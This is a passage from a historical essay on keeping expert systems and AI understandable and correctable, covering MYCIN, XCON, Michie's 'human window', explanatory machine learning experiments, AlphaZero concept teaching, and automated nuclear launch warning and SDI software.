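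### Why doctors did not use it

MYCIN never entered routine care. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal position would be. It was also laborious to use, because the doctor had to type answers to a long series of questions. The steroid consultation had already reached question 23.

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, thought that much of the resistance to programs of this type came from their design. He described a hypothetical computer consultant that asks for data, delivers a solution and offers to justify it. The user only collects data for the machine and filters out its bad answers. Although the user can in principle overrule it, a doctor who is responsible for the outcome and can only accept or reject the advice may always reject it, or may stop making real decisions because the consequences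 of overruling the computer and being wrong would be too serious.

Woods added that researchers knew very little about how well people can spot a machine's wrong answers, or whether they keep that skill once the machine does most of the work. A doctor could work through each case alone and compare the result with the program's, but then the program would save no effort. This is a serious objection to relying on explanation for control. Doctors could check MYCIN's reasoning by asking WHY, but those who most needed its advice were probably the least able to tell when a rule was wrong.

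### What a trace of the rules leaves out

William Clancey found another limit when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show students which rules applied to a case but not why the rules were true.

One MYCIN rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug binds to developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. If a student asks why MYCIN did not recommend tetracycline, the program can cite only the rule and the child's age. The missing reason matters for control because doctors need it to judge when to make an exception. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth may still use the drug if nothing else will save the child's life. The rule alone doesn't show whether breaking it would cause stained teeth or death.

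The rules also left out the reasons for the order in which MYCIN did things. It established that an infection was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because the rule writers had put the conditions in that order. This was sensible medical strategy, but it existed only as a sequence of clauses, so the program could not explain it. In other places the order was arbitrary. Clancey points out that MYCIN would consider alcoholism before steroids simply because someone had entered the alcoholism rule (number 535) before the steroid rule (number 543).

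Even the certainty factors were hard to interpret. Clancey found that the factors in rules about the causes of disease generally mixed the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw 0.4 beside an organism could not tell whether it was fairly likely, or unlikely but too dangerous to ignore.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians, like MYCIN, very often could not say why the rules were correct. The project had recorded their practice accurately, but some of the reasons behind it may never have been available to record.

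Clancey proposed storing three further kinds of knowledge with each rule: the strategy for deciding when to consider it, the structure that relates its terms (such as a classification of diseases) and the support that justifies it. For a rule linking steroids to certain bacteria, the support would be that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria already living in the body can cause an infection. He and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept its strategy in separate rules and could therefore explain it.

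William Swartout made a similar criticism in 1983 and offered a different remedy. His program XPLAIN automatically generated a consulting program from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and recorded each step in the derivation. In his example, a program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis could explain that it lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium because calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. According to Preece, the Explainable Expert Systems project, in which Swartout also took part, extended this approach in the early 1990s and let users hold a dialogue with the program about its reasons.

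Both remedies require somebody to write down much more knowledge, and that knowledge can be wrong too. A mistaken medical fact in XPLAIN's sources would produce a mistaken program together with a well-organised justification for it. But they would make correction easier, because an editor who can see what a rule is for has a better chance of predicting what will happen if it changes. MYCIN's own experts had this problem. Davis reports that over the years they sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make very little sense, which is why TEIRESIAS required a reason for each new one. (The computer scientist Donald Michie was more impressed by MYCIN and took it as a model for machines whose reasoning people can follow.)

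### XCON and correction at scale

MYCIN remained a research program, but XCON did commercial work for years and had to keep up with a changing range of products. Customers ordered Digital's VAX computers as collections of parts, typically about 90 per system. Somebody had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went. In 1978 Digital and a group at Carnegie Mellon University under John McDermott began developing XCON, a rule-based program first called R1, to do this. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that three earlier attempts at automation had failed, partly because the programmers had used conventional methods that made the programs hard to understand and change.

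The first prototype, tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. It made mistakes, and Digital nearly cancelled the project three times because people had expected it to perform like an expert from the start. The company then set up a system for correcting it. A group sorted each reported problem into one of five categories: a wrong description of a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an error in the order as entered, or a misunderstanding by the person reporting it. Each of the first four categories had one named person responsible for repairs.

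By 1986 XCON could configure more than 97% of the VAX-11 orders that Digital received, and it did so more accurately and consistently than the human editors had. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by that year with 95–98% accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy applied to all 80,000 orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of them contained errors. A wrong configuration usually meant a delay while the customer waited for parts.

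XCON's setting made its mistakes much easier to correct than MYCIN's would have been. Staff didn't need a panel of eight specialists to recognise a mistake, because a component either fits in a cabinet or doesn't. Mistakes also came to light fairly soon and were rarely dangerous, and the company had a strong financial reason to report them, since customers paid only once their machines were working.

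The repairs required a great deal of work, however. XCON had grown to about 3,500 rules by 1986, and its development had taken more than 50 person-years after the prototype. Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 of the added rules by purpose:

- Somewhat less than 40% made major refinements to the program's knowledge.
- About 10% made minor refinements to its output.
- About 35% covered new types of computer.
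- About 15% extended the task, for example to laying out cables.

The major refinements alone therefore took nearly 1,000 rules, more than the entire prototype had contained. Bobrow and colleagues judged the cost of maintenance "still high" even with rules, which were supposed to reduce it, although the savings more than justified the cost.

### Why readable rules can make an unreadable program

Part of the explanation is that the number of pairs of rules that might affect each other grows faster than the number of rules. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* rules, so when the number of rules grew less than fivefold, from 750 to 3,500, the number of pairs grew almost 22-fold, from 280,875 to 6,123,250. The rules in most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but an editor has to know which ones do, and can't learn this from the text of a single rule.

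XCON's rules also combined facts about computers with instructions about what to do next. A typical rule applied when the program was fitting modules into a cabinet and had chosen which module to try next. It switched the program to checking whether there was enough panel space for another component. McDermott's group wrote the rules in OPS5, a language that allowed many rules to match at once and then picked one, preferring rules that matched recent facts and, among otherwise equal candidates, rules with more conditions. If an editor added a condition to make a rule more cautious, the rule would match less often, but when it did match, it might now take precedence over a rule that used to go before it. Anyone could read the new condition and agree with it without foreseeing this effect.

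Grouping the rules reduces the problem. If a designer could divide 3,500 rules into 35 groups of 100 and guarantee that rules in different groups never affected each other, only 173,250 pairs would remain, fewer than in the prototype. That is difficult to guarantee because the rules for assembling a computer have to share facts about space, power and cables.

Digital eventually rebuilt XCON in a more structured form. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, cite a 1987 study of the new version's maintainability, subtitled "Coping with the problems of a very large rulebase". The redesign used a method called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". The name suggests that its designers wanted to make explicit the problem-solving steps that the original rules had expressed only through their interactions, much as Clancey had done for MYCIN. The redesign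 required programmers who understood the whole system, because no expert could have achieved it by correcting one rule at a time.

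## Michie's proposal that machines reason on a human scale

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, expected large computer systems of every kind to become as hard to follow as XCON's rules, and he proposed artificial intelligence as the solution. In 1984 Michie and Johnston predicted that the machines of the 1990s would become uncontrollable if designers kept adding power to existing kinds of program. They thought the danger came from very capable machines that think too differently from their users, so they wanted programs that store knowledge and reason with it in roughly the way people do.

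### Two control rooms

Michie and Johnston started with cases in which people had the authority to intervene but did not understand what was happening. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a small valve stuck at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and cut off the secondary cooling water. The reactor core overheated, and a relief valve stuck open, releasing radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. One inspector later said he had missed a sign of a hydrogen explosion because so much else was going on. President Carter's commission found that the operators' inappropriate action had turned an incident into a serious accident, and blamed "confusion".

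The second case was a highly automated steel mill that the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened at IJmuiden in 1975. It produced less than plants with traditional controls. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand how the control programs worked. The operators had become so unsure of themselves that they stood back until something was clearly going wrong, and sometimes left the controls unattended. The new design also enclosed the steel strip, so they couldn't see what they were rolling.

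Both cases show that being able to intervene helps little without understanding, but neither tests Michie's remedy. The same is true of the third example, a series of false missile alarms at NORAD, the American air defence command. At Three Mile Island, better sorting of the alarms might have helped without any change to how a machine reasoned. Hoogovens is more relevant, since the operators could not follow the program's decisions, but the consultants mainly asked for displays that would explain those decisions and for closer contact with the process.

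Michie and Johnston thought better displays would not be enough for the hardest tasks. They compared putting a user-friendly front end on a very complex program to giving a powerful telescope to someone in Dover who wants to see the Eiffel Tower. They used chess as evidence that some programs have nothing useful to display.

### Thompson's chess table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories brought a program to a computing conference in Toronto. It played only one chess endgame, king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, he had computed the endgame to settle a dispute with the chess master David Levy about whether this was feasible.

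The program contained no chess strategy. Thompson had made a computer work out the best move in each of about four million positions and store the answers in a table. Such a program works backwards from positions that are already decided, finding every position from which a player can force one of them and repeating the process until it has covered every position. During a game it only has to look up the current position.

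The side with the queen can force a win from almost any starting position. Thompson invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to show how. They repeatedly failed, although every position they faced was winning. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this endgame, but the program kept separating them and so delayed defeat for as long as possible. Berliner and Day wanted to know the program's strategy, but Thompson could only tell them that its moves were in the table.

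Michie and Johnston asked readers to imagine two supervisors watching a similar program run a factory or an air traffic system. The program does something as strange as separating the king and rook, and the supervisors have to decide whether it has broken down, but they have no way to tell an excellent decision from a fault.

But the example also counts against human supervision. Thompson's table was right where the masters' rule was wrong, so a supervisor relying on ordinary chess knowledge would have overruled good moves. An explanation could have prevented this only if the reasons for those moves were simple enough for a person to follow.

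### The human window

The table is an extreme case of *look-up*, which uses a great deal of memory and almost no processing. The opposite extreme, *look-ahead*, stores little and searches through possible futures. Thompson's chess machine Belle examined several million future positions before each move, and Michie and Johnston estimated that it could beat 499 of every 500 players. A look-ahead program can print its whole analysis, but nobody could take it all in. By their figures, the brain makes about 18 mental discriminations a second during intellectual work. Even at one discrimination per position, a person would need more than 15 hours to go through a million positions.

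A supervisor therefore gets too little to understand from look-up and too much from look-ahead. Michie and Johnston called the narrow band between these extremes the *human window*, where a program's memory and processing are both on a human scale. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but they can store perhaps 10^10 bits of information by the age of 50. They therefore rely on a large stock of familiar patterns and short chains of reasoning. Rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN, which could answer a user's WHY and HOW questions, came closest to the human window.

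Size alone does not determine whether a program reasons on a human scale. The four million moves in Thompson's table, at about five bits each, come to 20 million bits, or 0.2% of that lifetime capacity. Someone who memorised the table would play the endgame perfectly but could not explain a move, because the table contains no goals, threats or plans.

Michie and Johnston accepted a black box for simpler jobs such as scheduling, as long as it did what its users wanted. But they thought society might one day refuse to certify an impenetrable system on which many people depended. They wanted the decisions of any system that important to be "not only scrutable but refutable", meaning that people could examine a decision and show when it was wrong.

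### What transparency costs

They also considered an objection they called "technomorphic". According to this objection, machines and brains have different strengths and so work best with different methods, and a programmer has no reason to copy human defects. Michie and Johnston agreed that machines and brains differ but replied that efficiency was not the only criterion. They argued that designers should give up some performance for transparency, and could do so because computers, unlike people, were getting cheaper.

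This reply works well if the price of transparency is extra computing time. It is weaker if the price is more wrong decisions. Suppose a program makes errors at rate *e*, and its supervisor catches a share *c* of them but wrongly overrules a share *r* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*.

If an opaque program with no effective supervision errs 2% of the time, and a human-scale program errs 5% of the time, the human-scale program is safer only when its supervisor catches more than 60% of its errors. If the supervisor also overrules 1% of its correct decisions, the supervisor must catch more than 79% of its errors.

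People may also be reluctant to use an accurate program if its reasoning is opaque. Michie and Johnston described a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that had the potential to save lives but could not explain its reasoning. Doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that the trend could be reversed when he debated Michie on television. Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, summarised his view that computer systems were already too complicated for anyone to understand, and that nobody could dismantle them without replacing them. Tebbutt thought that programs able to explain their reasoning would be an improvement, provided they were allowed time to do it, a condition Wiener had worried about in 1960.

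### Shapiro's attempt to build inside the window

Alen Shapiro, who completed his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1983, tried to produce a program that was both correct and readable. He chose an endgame in which White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen and Black has a rook. It has 209,718 legal positions, and White wins 129,825 of them.

Shapiro used ID3, a learning program that takes classified examples and produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads to an answer. Earlier researchers had obtained trees that classified every position in other endgames correctly, but chess experts found them hard to understand. In Shapiro's method, *structured induction*, experts therefore first broke the endgame into nine small problems, each with four to seven board features to consider. ID3 then learned a separate tree for each problem, and the answers to some became questions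 in others.

Gaines (1995), in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, reports that the complete solution had only 122 nodes, the points in the trees at which the program asks a question or gives an answer. This is a remarkable reduction from more than 200,000 positions. The top level also makes sense to a chess player. White wins unless the rook is safe from capture and one of four other things is true:

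- Black has a simple way to delay the pawn's promotion.
- A black piece controls the promotion square.
- White is in stalemate.
- Black threatens a delayed skewer, an attack through one piece on another behind it.

Gaines nevertheless found the nine trees fairly hard to understand and the combined tree incomprehensible. He rewrote them as general rules with exceptions, which were easier to follow. He also had a program learn such rules directly from the 3,196 distinct combinations of features, without the division into nine problems, and it arrived at a similar structure. But experts had already chosen the features, and much of the result's readability came from their knowledge of which aspects of a position mattered.

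Industry used structured induction on a much larger scale. *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* (Muggleton and Michie, 1996) describes BMT, an expert system used at Siemens, whose builders produced 30,000 rules in nine person-years. XCON had taken more than 50 person-years to reach about 3,500 rules. This comparison is about the work needed to write rules, though, and does not show that anyone could understand 30,000 of them together.

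### Two layers instead of one

By 1996 Michie had accepted a compromise. He and Muggleton proposed that software that deals with people should have two layers. The lower layer would calculate by whatever method was efficient. The upper layer would hold knowledge as logical statements, which people could question while the program ran and which the program could revise in response.

Their example was an electronic diary. A user enters a few Thursday meetings by clicking on dates, skipping Thursdays that fall on a public holiday or a child's birthday. The upper layer infers the rule (every Thursday except public holidays and the children's birthdays) and states it in English for the user to approve. Ordinary code in the lower layer handles the screen and date arithmetic.

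Muggleton and Michie called such an exchange intelligible if the concepts the machine used in it stayed logically equivalent to some of the user's. Where nobody needed to understand what a machine had learned, they recommended whatever method predicted best. This approach gives up less performance than the 1984 proposal, but it creates a new risk that the upper layer will clearly describe something the lower layer does not do. MYCIN's explanation routines could be wrong in the same way if someone changed its interpreter.

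### Measuring whether explanations help

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A *weak* learner predicts better as it gets more data. A *strong* one also states in symbols what it has learned. An *ultra-strong* one teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the last standard makes explanation testable.

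Muggleton and colleagues made Michie's proposal measurable in 2018. According to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), they defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. In their experiments, people classified new examples better after seeing logical rules learned by a machine.

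In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then asked whether such rules could do harm. Three trials with noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players capture territories on three islands but win with the same patterns.

A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. In terms of the original game, the two-move rule is to leave the opponent no open lines while creating two at once, since the opponent can block only one. The three-move rule is to create a single open line, let the opponent block it, and then apply the two-move rule. All participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine more with the correct answers, and then answered another 15. Half also saw explanations based on the rules during training.

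The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. Explanations helped with wins in two moves (*p* = 0.028) and made no clear difference to wins in one. With wins in three moves, people who saw the explanations did worse afterwards (*p* = 0.005). The explanations were correct, so an accurate account of a good strategy can make people worse at judging moves.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", a more precise version of Michie's idea. A rule has to save effort compared with solving the problem directly, which the one-move rule does not. It also has to be small enough to learn. Ai and colleagues model a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules. If a strategy has *n* clauses, and a learner has *m* templates for a clause, *p* basic concepts and at most *j* conditions per clause, the number of possible sets is

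*m*^*n* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*).

In the Island Game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so each clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Four clauses give about a million possibilities, and the seven clauses of the three-move rule give 34 billion. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group rarely used more than two clauses and a small group of students rarely used more than four.

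This explanation is plausible but needs an independent test, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from participants in the same experiment. The game is also far simpler than anything that needs a supervisor.

### Efficient methods win

Most developers followed the technomorphic view. *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that most modern machine learning systems, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, meet only Michie's weak standard. Michie and Johnston had expected that as computers became cheaper, developers would use the extra computing power to make their systems transparent. Developers mostly used it for larger searches and larger neural networks, which performed better.

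These methods may be less alien than Thompson's table. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside its network. So a system optimised only to win can develop some human ideas by itself. It is harder to say what people can do about the ideas they do not share with it.

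### Whether teaching can widen the window

In 1984 Michie and Johnston thought that machines' structures had to change because people's mental structures could not. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) hoped to change people as well, by building programs that would tutor experts in subjects too complex for them to master alone.

Their first results were discouraging. John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the endgame of two bishops against a knight using a complete database from Thompson, but mastered only part of it. They then sent 13 grandmasters a perfect 71-move solution to a harder endgame, queen against two bishops, and asked them to describe its phases. Three replied, and all asked that their comments remain private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, although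 some may have just been busy.

They had more success with CIGOL, a program that could invent a concept and ask a person to name it. In one session, a user gave it two illegal chess positions in which the kings stood too close together. CIGOL first suggested a generalisation that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation, temporarily called p39, that linked row 4 to row 5 and row 5 to row 6. The user named it "adjacent". A person could then use the program's concept, but only because they already had that concept.

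Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach concepts that people might not have. They compared the activity in AlphaZero's network along the line of play it preferred with the activity along inferior lines. They then looked for a simple pattern, a list of numbers *v* that were mostly zero, satisfying

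*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity on the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity on an inferior one. Such a pattern is at least as strong in the good plan as in the bad one, and may therefore represent a reason for choosing it.

Schut and colleagues kept fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts. They first removed the 97.6% that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them too well. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or have applied to a single position, so the 2% figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

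Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
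| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, and without that weakness White's queen sacrifice several moves later would have lost.

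The result is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the training may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule out these explanations. The researchers made that comparison when they taught the weaker versions of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters.

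The grandmasters also learned from examples, without any description of the concepts. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. Someone who has learned this way may be able to predict more of a machine's moves, which helps with supervision. But Michie also wanted people to be able to show that a machine's decision was wrong. The test could not measure this ability because it treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer.

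Teaching in stages may help with larger concepts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) argues that learners have fewer possibilities to search when they can reuse a concept they already know. In the Island Game, for example, someone who already knew the rule for winning in two moves would have much less to learn before winning in three. Language models could in principle write such lessons cheaply, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that the models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

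Even successful teaching may not change what a supervisor decides. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues noted that after training, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. The researchers suspected that the players had learned the new idea but still trusted more familiar strategies.

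## Expert systems for nuclear launch warning

Michie wanted people to be able to show when a machine's decision was wrong, which takes time. In the 1980s, some planners considered using expert systems in deciding whether to fire nuclear missiles in response to a warning of attack, a decision that must be made within minutes.

Under a policy of *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before the enemy can destroy them on the ground. The enemy therefore gains much less by striking first. But the sensors may be wrong, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

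### Why planners thought of automating the judgement

According to *Nuclear War and Computer Generated Nuclear Alerts* (1985), conventional bombers took twelve hours from take-off to attack, which left diplomats time to exchange cables. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of one, according to the National Security Archive, but less for a missile fired from a nearby submarine. The chain of warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain was meant to give at least 15 minutes, according to the US Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*.

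By the 1980s NATO and the Warsaw Pact had also installed missiles in Europe within eight minutes' flight of their targets. Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay written with the group Computing and Social Responsibility, described how this encouraged planners to consider automation. People were too slow and fallible to judge a mass of imprecise sensor readings in eight minutes. Planners could answer that a computer would do it, and few people on either side of the debate knew enough about computers to challenge them.

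Engineers were also optimistic about expert systems for military work in general. Harvey Fiala, a software engineer at Rockwell International, argued that artificial intelligence was advanced enough for 32% of all software for space and missile defence.

Launch on warning also had critics inside the weapons establishment. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* cites Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who thought in 1969 that the policy was technically viable but feared what would happen after a false alarm, or after a small or accidental Soviet attack. The second fear applies even to a perfect detector, because a computer could correctly report a single missile fired by mistake and launching everything in reply would still be a terrible decision.

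### Three false alarms and how people caught them

On 5 October 1960 the new radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a missile attack to the air defence command NORAD. The signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). In fact the radar's pulses had bounced off the rising moon. Time's *Science*, a profile of the radar's builder, noted that the radars "worked up to every specification".

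The officers on duty noticed that the computers showed no point of origin for the objects and predicted no points of impact, and the commander decided that it was not an attack, according to Time's *Television Actuals*. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular account, adds that the officer in charge, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely.

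Thompson estimated that verifying the alarm took 15 to 20 minutes. The radars were meant to give 15 minutes' warning, so real missiles might have been landing by the time the check was finished. That was acceptable in 1960 because Slemon could wait, but under launch on warning he would have had to decide before he finished checking.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 came instead from a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. A technician put the tape into a computer, which for unexplained reasons sent the data to the main American warning centres, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. Ten fighter aircraft took off, and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert, The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reports. Officers caught the error when they checked the satellites and radars directly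 and found no missiles.

In June 1980 a chip failed in the equipment that sent warning messages from NORAD to other command posts. The chip was cheap, as the title of Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* indicates. NORAD continually tested the lines with messages reporting zero missiles, and the failed chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the missile counts differed between command posts and made no sense as an attack, and the sensors again showed no missiles.

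Less serious alarms were routine. According to The Harvard Crimson, officers held 3,703 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 to discuss what was on their displays. They held another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack, and five of a more serious kind called threat assessments. They never held a missile attack conference, the highest level.

In all three cases, people compared the warning with information that did not come from the faulty part. Someone looking only at the main display in November 1979 would have seen convincing signs of an attack.

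### Thompson's argument

Thompson conceded that engineers might build reliable hardware and write software that did exactly what its specification required. He argued that the whole system would still fail, because the specification would leave something out.

His everyday example is a billing program that charges customers for the units they have used minus the units they have already paid for. A customer who has used nothing more receives a bill for £0.00. The program has followed its rule correctly, but its designers did not anticipate this case. They apologise, add a condition and carry on. Digital's staff improved XCON in the same way, by correcting it after each wrong order.

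Thompson's larger example is the 1965 blackout of the north-eastern United States and neighbouring parts of Canada. He wrote that every computer involved in running the grid worked to specification, but that the specification had not anticipated a particular combination of generator problems. Investigators instead traced the start of the blackout to a protective relay, a switch that disconnects an overloaded line, which engineers had set for lower loads than the line later carried. The relay still caused a disaster while working as specified, but its specification was out of date.

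The designers of a billing program can eventually cover most situations because the program handles simple quantities, but a warning system has to interpret ambiguous readings whose meaning depends on their context. A strong radar echo from just above the horizon could come from missiles or the moon, and the program can distinguish them only if its designers thought to account for the moon. Thompson concluded that "there will always be another moonrise". According to a post in the Humanist Discussion Group's *the infallible computer*, Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, used almost the same words at a 1985 conference on unintended nuclear war.

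Engineers cannot fill the gap with simulated attacks, because they base both the simulation and the specification on their own understanding of what might happen. If they didn't think of the moon when writing the rules, they probably left it out of the simulation too.

Thompson did not object to expert systems in general. He thought it foolhardy to rely on automatic decisions only where two conditions both hold:

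- The situation is so complex, and depends so much on context, that describing every possibility beforehand is extremely difficult.
- People cannot correct mistakes through the ordinary cycle of use, failure and modification.

Both are true of launch on warning, since after a mistaken launch there may be nobody left to fix the program. He thought both were also true of nuclear reactor safety systems. He argued that such a system needs human supervision, so nobody should use one where people cannot supervise it effectively. He did not expect technical progress to change this: "Not now, not in five years, not ever."

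The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support this argument less directly than the moonrise does. The chip failure was a hardware fault, which Thompson had set aside. The training tape incident was partly a human mistake, although designers who had foreseen it could have kept test data off the live displays. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) took a wider view that covers all three incidents, asking about the danger when critical systems break down "or otherwise fail to meet our intentions".

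### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas reached a similar conclusion about a different system. In March 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which would have used sensors and weapons, many in orbit, to destroy missiles in flight. Parnas was a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft programs for more than eight years and had no general objection to defence research. He joined the initiative's advisory panel on computing, resigned on 28 June 1985, and explained why in eight short essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

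Parnas started from the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a system that varies smoothly, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who tests a few cases can trust the ones in between. Software does not vary smoothly, and it has too many possible states to test them all. Programmers make it reliable by using it and repairing it. Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to fix their programs, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

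The missile shield would have allowed none of this. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was for, and that war would be too short for repairs or for much human intervention. Its designers would not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day. Parnas knew of programs that kept working despite faults, but only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. The shield met none of these requirements. (A mathematical proof would not help, he added, because nobody had a trustworthy specification to prove the program against.)

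Some of the initiative's supporters hoped that artificial intelligence would solve the problem. Parnas was especially hostile to rule-based programming, which he considered dangerous. He wrote that the rules researchers obtain by studying experts turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". The researchers then add a rule whenever they find a case that the old ones do not handle, and end up with a program that nobody understands well. With such a program, he wrote, "one never knows when the program will fail."

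The standard reply was XCON, the one expert system that everyone cited as a practical success. Parnas had read that it was a maintenance nightmare, and believed that good conventional programming would do the job better. He was right about the maintenance, since Digital had to restructure the program, but earlier attempts with conventional methods had failed, which weakens his second claim. His best argument against an expert system for missile defence was that such a system copies an expert, and no living person was experienced at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

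### The Eastport reply

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, concluded in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that the software was feasible with technology that could be ready within several years, provided that designers chose the right overall structure. But it agreed with Parnas that nobody would write ten million lines of code without errors, and that expert systems, automatic programming and proofs would not be enough on their own. It also judged that the designs contractors had shown it would probably fail, because the software was too complicated and nobody could test it adequately.

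The Eastport group proposed making the parts of the missile shield depend less on each other. In a tightly coordinated system, a central computer tracks every missile and assigns every shot. Under the group's proposal, small battle groups of satellites would choose their own targets using local information. Some battle groups would then fire at the same missile, but the panel's preliminary simulations suggested that this would take only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination. The panel thought simpler software was well worth the extra hardware.

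Testing would also become much easier. The panel compared the shield to America's own nuclear missiles, which nobody had ever fired all at once. If 16 of 20 test launches hit their targets, planners can estimate how many missiles in a large force would hit, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. Similarly, if each battle group works alone, tests of one group provide evidence about all of them. Different companies could build different groups, so they would not all contain the same mistake.

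The Eastport group also wanted the software to show how far it could be trusted. The system might report 600 ± 400 launches if several sensors disagreed, but 600 ± 4 if they agreed closely, which would give a commander much better grounds for acting. This is a sensible form of self-monitoring and would have helped with the contradictory displays of June 1980.

This is a good answer to programming errors and breakdowns, but a weaker one to Thompson. A new Soviet decoy could still fool battle groups built by different companies if none of the companies knew about it. All the groups would pass their tests and then fail together, and the 16-out-of-20 calculation would be worthless. An enemy would also be looking for such a decoy, whereas the confusion over the moon was accidental. The panel recommended using several independent simulators and teams to invent attacks, which would find some omissions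 but could not show that none remained. It accepted that simulation could not completely replace testing.

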